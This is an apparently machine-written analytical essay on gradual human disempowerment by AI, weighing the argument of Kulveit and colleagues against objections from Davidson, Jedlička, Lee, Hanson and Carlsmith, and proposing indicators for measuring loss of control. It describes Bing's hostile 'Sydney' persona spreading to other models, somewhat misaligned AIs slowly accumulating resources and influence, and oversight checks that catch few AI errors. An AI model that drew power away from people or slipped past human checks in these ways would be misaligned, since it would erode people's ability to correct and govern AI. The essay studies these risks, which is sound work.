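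The argument about culture is less familiar. Until now an idea could survive only if people passed it on, so ideas that ruined their followers tended to die out with them. Now AI systems can create ideas and pass them on too. In early 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a moody and hostile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, the posts became training data for later models, and some models from other companies now adopt the same personality after a few lines of prompting. Sydney did little harm, but it spread partly because machines could reproduce it easily.

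Kulveit and colleagues doubt that each system would correct the others. If workers lose their wages, for example, the state could tax AI companies and pay everyone an income, but citizens would then depend on a state that no longer depended on them. The companies would also have money to lobby against the tax. Kulveit and colleagues propose several remedies, including mandatory human oversight, AI delegates that represent people's interests, and taxes on AI revenue, but they admit that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process.

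### Relative and absolute disempowerment

Suppose people's total income doubles while the whole economy grows twelvefold. If they started with 60 per cent of all income, they now have 10 per cent, even though they are richer. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative disempowerment*. Most of the economy might now consist of AI systems building computers for other AI systems, and people would have little say in it. Now suppose these systems also need land and energy, and their demand triples the price of everything people buy. People can afford a third less than they could at the start. If this continues until they struggle to meet basic needs, the disempowerment is *absolute*.

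Kulveit and colleagues illustrate relative disempowerment in culture with Indigenous peoples in North America, whose cultures remain marginal in the countries around them even though many of their artists now have better tools and wider audiences than ever. They suggest that an example of absolute disempowerment is cattle on an industrial farm, which live inside a system they neither understand nor influence.

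A smaller share of power isn't always a loss. A comment on an essay by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith points out that population growth also reduces everyone's relative power, yet few people would be better off in a world of 800 million than in one of 8 billion. If control means being able to achieve one's goals, a falling share matters only for goals that compete with somebody else's. People with 10 per cent of a huge economy could still eat well and visit their friends, but they might be unable to decide how their country's land is used or to slow the process down.

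Either kind of loss of control could in principle be temporary. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) counts disempowerment as permanent only if people have lost meaningful influence and will never again have a realistic way to restore it. The point at which a society meets this definition is much harder to locate than a plant's point of no return. Applying the definition also requires judging whose influence counts, because some people could keep a great deal while most lose theirs.

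### Everyone, or nearly everyone

The AI researcher Tom Davidson centres his criticism on that distinction in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). He argues that if AI systems do what their owners want, the income that workers lose goes to the people who own the capital. Governments could tax any income that AI systems earned for themselves. People with money would still decide which films and ideas found an audience. The few dozen people who run the leading states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose power, and it is hard to see why they would keep competing if the answer was yes.

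Davidson concludes that the most convincing versions of the argument either depend on misaligned AI or end with a few people holding power. He guesses that a future in which every human loses power even though AI systems remain aligned is about ten times less likely than either of these.

This is a strong objection to the claim that *humanity* would lose control, but it gives most people little comfort. If a thousand owners controlled everything, some humans would still be in control, but roughly eight billion others would have lost control because of AI. Ownership isn't perfectly safe either. Kulveit and colleagues cite an argument by the AI researcher Beren Millidge that England's landed aristocrats entered the industrial revolution in a strong position and still lost power to entrepreneurs.

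Davidson also tried to make the best case for the view he was criticising, and found it more convincing than he had expected. He imagines about 20 leading AI companies and hundreds of smaller firms that adapt their models. People who let an AI spend some resources on its own aims get ahead of those who don't, and gradually adopt beliefs that justify letting it. People who object use less AI and fall behind. The AIs in this scenario are somewhat misaligned, but none of them tries to take over.

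He also argues that handing decisions to a competent and well-aligned AI could increase people's control, because they would be more likely to get what they want. This is true as long as they can still change their minds and take the decisions back. He adds that a gradual problem leaves time to respond. The ozone treaty supports this point, but ozone depletion did not weaken the governments that signed the treaty, whereas Kulveit and colleagues fear a process that gradually weakens the means of correcting it.

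### Whether people would push back

Petr Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) that such stories leave out politics and that their feedback loops only ever make things worse. In them, societies slide towards disaster without strikes, new parties or mass movements, which is not how people have usually reacted to new technology. He expects some of the largest upheavals to come from people anticipating powerful AI, possibly before it arrives.

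A simple model shows what the disagreement turns on. Let H be people's influence over society, from 0 (none) to 1 (full), and suppose that

yearly change in H = rH(1 − H) − kH

The second term is the influence that people lose as AI replaces them, at a rate k. The first is what they win back. It grows with how much they have lost, since that gives them a reason to fight, and with how much they have left, since they need some influence to fight with. If r is larger than k, influence settles at

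H = 1 − k/r

With r at 10 per cent a year, people end up with 0.6 of full influence if k is 4 per cent a year and 0.2 if k is 8 per cent. If k reaches 10 per cent, their influence dwindles towards zero.

Jedlička is right that a forecast is incomplete without r. But resistance has to be strong enough, and Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to reduce r as well as increase k, for example by helping governments predict and prevent protests. In the model, people recover from any loss that leaves them some control, as long as k later falls and they can still push back. So r matters more than k for whether a loss is permanent, though nobody has measured either number.

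### Whether humanity ever steered

In *Are We Losing Control?* (2021), the engineer Edward A. Lee answers no, because "we can't lose what we don't have". He finds it absurd to suppose that 7.8 billion people could collectively control anything. In his view, technology evolves, and engineers supply the mutations. He quotes the French philosopher Alain, who argued that the sea designs Brittany's fishing boats, because builders can copy only the boats that come back. Similarly, Lee suspects that teenagers have shaped Facebook more than its programmers have.

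The view resembles that of sociologists who hold that outsiders can only perturb a social system. If Runciman is right that people handed control to states and corporations long ago, losing control to AI would also be less new. Lee has some good evidence for the view. Privacy laws, for instance, have led to many pop-up notices but have done little to protect privacy.

But Lee ends by saying that people can nudge technology, and that gentle nudges can redirect even a supertanker. A captain who can reliably nudge a supertanker into port controls where it goes. Alain's boat-builders also had some control, since they could choose to build for fishing or cargo, even if the sea determined which designs survived. And the countries that phased out chlorofluorocarbons did more than nudge. In the later chapter *Are We In Control?* (2024), Lee asks to what extent humans control technology. This is a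 better question because people can have partial control and lose some of it. If countries achieve three in ten of the goals they set together, and later only one in ten, they have lost two-thirds of the little control they had.

Ordinary people had almost no control over their governments for most of history, and democracy may turn out to be a brief exception, according to the introduction to Robert Wiblin's interview with David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors. Most people alive today could lose a lot of political influence and still have more than a French peasant had in 1700. But the king needed peasants for grain, taxes and soldiers. If AI removed that need, people could end up with less influence than the peasant had.

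### Descendants with different values

The economist Robin Hanson has a different reason for doubting that AI would take away control that people now have. In *AI fear is mostly fear of future* (2023), he assumes that human cultures can change enormously, that they have changed at roughly the pace of technology and the economy, and that this pace will probably increase more than fiftyfold within a century or so. If so, our descendants will soon have values very different from ours, with or without AI. A decade might bring as much cultural change as a thousand years at the present rate, so many people would live to see themselves outnumbered and overpowered by people who disagree with them.

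Hanson (2023), in *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, argues that people have mistaken a general fear of the future for a fear of AI. He attributes the extra fear of machines partly to prejudice and partly to ignorance of what they will be like. He also worries about the remedy, because he thinks that if people could have foreseen the changes of the past few centuries, they would have voted against most of them, including many that we now call progress.

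One crux is how much human values have changed. In *Tales from the Drift Wars*, Lantz describes a debate in which Hanson's opponent asked whether they had changed that much, and Hanson listed gender, family, work and religion as areas of great change. Some needs have changed very little. A grandchild who rejects all her grandparents' beliefs still needs food, clean air and somewhere to live, as they did, so she has reason to preserve these things. An AI system may not have these needs, so it may lack that reason.

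Hanson expects AI systems to resemble us, because companies will design them for roles that people used to fill, and the law will restrain them as it restrains people. In *Does AI risk “other” the AIs?* (2024), Carlsmith thinks Hanson concludes this too quickly, because fitting into an economy doesn't require human values, and laws may not bind AI systems that hold most of the hard power.

He then supposes, for the sake of argument, that Hanson is right and that human values would drift, without AI, until our descendants created a world we would find worthless even after careful reflection. This would be a reason to try to influence the future more, but not a reason to worry less about AI.

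People often answer that we should be glad the ancient Greeks didn't impose their values on us. Carlsmith replies that almost anyone, including people who valued cruelty, would be glad of the process that gave them their values. A better test is whether the Greeks themselves would, on reflection, have approved of how values changed. Aristotle defended slavery, but if good arguments would have changed his mind, preventing its abolition would have been a mistake by his own standards, and he had a reason to leave later generations free. Hanson can't easily use this answer, because he thinks reasoning had little to do with how values changed.

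Still, Carlsmith shares some of Hanson's discomfort. In his summary of the essay's series, he warns against trying to control the future too tightly, and treats the risk from AI as largely a more intense form of the old problem of how people with different values can share power. Liberal societies already have ways to handle that problem, such as tolerance and limits on what anyone may do to others.

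If we define control as the ability to choose goals, a generation that fixed its values forever would take control away from the next, much as the wholesaler's founder did with his will. So people can want humanity to keep control without wanting their own opinions to win. The definition also explains why a willing handover is troubling. Chin and colleagues describe a small movement of "AI successionists" who would like digital minds to replace humanity, and a 2015 attempt to found a religion devoted to an AI godhead. If most people came to share these views and gladly gave up power, they would achieve their goal but lose the ability to choose another.

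### Measuring a loss across a whole society

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) notes that gradual disempowerment may go undetected because control decreases in small steps, and that the idea still lacks a formal definition. The paper recommends tracking it over time. But a decline in control isn't enough to show that AI is responsible, since something else may have been causing it for years. To test whether control would have declined without AI, researchers can check whether the decline sped up after people adopted AI and whether it is greatest where they use AI most.

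The share of income that goes to workers shows how difficult it is to separate AI's effects from earlier trends. Kulveit and colleagues describe the American share as stable for over a century. Another official measure, which covers most private business, fell from about 63 per cent in 2000 to about 57 per cent in 2016, before chatbots were useful. By 2025 it was about 54 per cent. If the earlier trend had continued, it would have been between 53 and 54 per cent, so these figures show no extra fall to attribute to AI. But most of the earlier fall was over by the early 2010s, and a trend measured from then shows a new decline. To decide between these readings, economists would have to compare occupations and firms that use AI heavily with similar ones that don't.

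Wages are an even worse early warning. In a simulation that Kulveit and colleagues present, wages rise while AI takes over the first tasks, because people become more productive at the rest. Wages collapse only shortly before AI can do everything, so a government that waited for them to fall would react late.

Tax revenue is clearer evidence of how much a government depends on workers. Personal income and payroll taxes supply more than four-fifths of US federal revenue, and taxes on company profits supply about a tenth. Personal income tax includes tax on investments, so the first figure overstates the contribution of work, but the government still needs people with jobs. Because ageing populations and new tax laws also change these proportions, the sign to look for is revenue shifting from wages to AI profits, followed by governments spending less on schooling or weakening citizens' rights.

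The rate at which people override automated recommendations can be a badly misleading measure of their control over decisions. Suppose an AI system makes mistakes in 2 per cent of cases and its human checkers catch 90 per cent of them. They override it in 1.8 per cent of cases. If the system makes mistakes in 20 per cent of cases and the checkers catch only 9 per cent of them, the override rate is the same. A better method is to plant known errors and count how many the checkers find.

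An approval process can look thorough and catch nothing. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea advertised a tumbler on the anniversary of a 1980 massacre of pro-democracy protesters, with a slogan that many Koreans thought mocked the victims. According to its internal investigation, a generative AI tool had produced the slogan. Chin and colleagues report that seven people took part in a four-stage approval process, that some signed without opening the attachments, and that somebody added the slogan later without sending it for approval. People approved documents carelessly before AI, as the robo-signers did, so a low catch rate is evidence about AI only if the same office caught more mistakes when people wrote the slogans.

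| Indicator | Sign of an older drift | Sign that AI is responsible | What it shows now |
|---|---|---|---|
| Workers' share of income | It was already falling at the same rate | It falls faster where firms use AI most | An American decline that began before modern AI |
| Governments' reliance on taxing workers | It changes with ageing or new tax laws | AI profits replace taxes on wages | American federal revenue still comes mostly from individuals |
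| Planted errors that human checkers find | They missed as many in human work | They find fewer as they come to rely on AI | No national figures, only experiments and single cases |
| Cost of giving a task back to people | Skills were already scarce | It rises as people stop doing the task | Isolated cases, such as Klarna rehiring staff |

None of these indicators measures control directly. Workers' share of income could fall to 20 per cent without much loss of control if everyone owned shares in the AI companies and could still vote out a government. It could also stay at 60 per cent while people did work assigned by AI systems, toward goals that nobody had chosen. The last row comes closest to separating a temporary loss from a permanent one. A government could test it by running a tax office or a hospital ward without its AI for a week and recording what the staff could no longer do.
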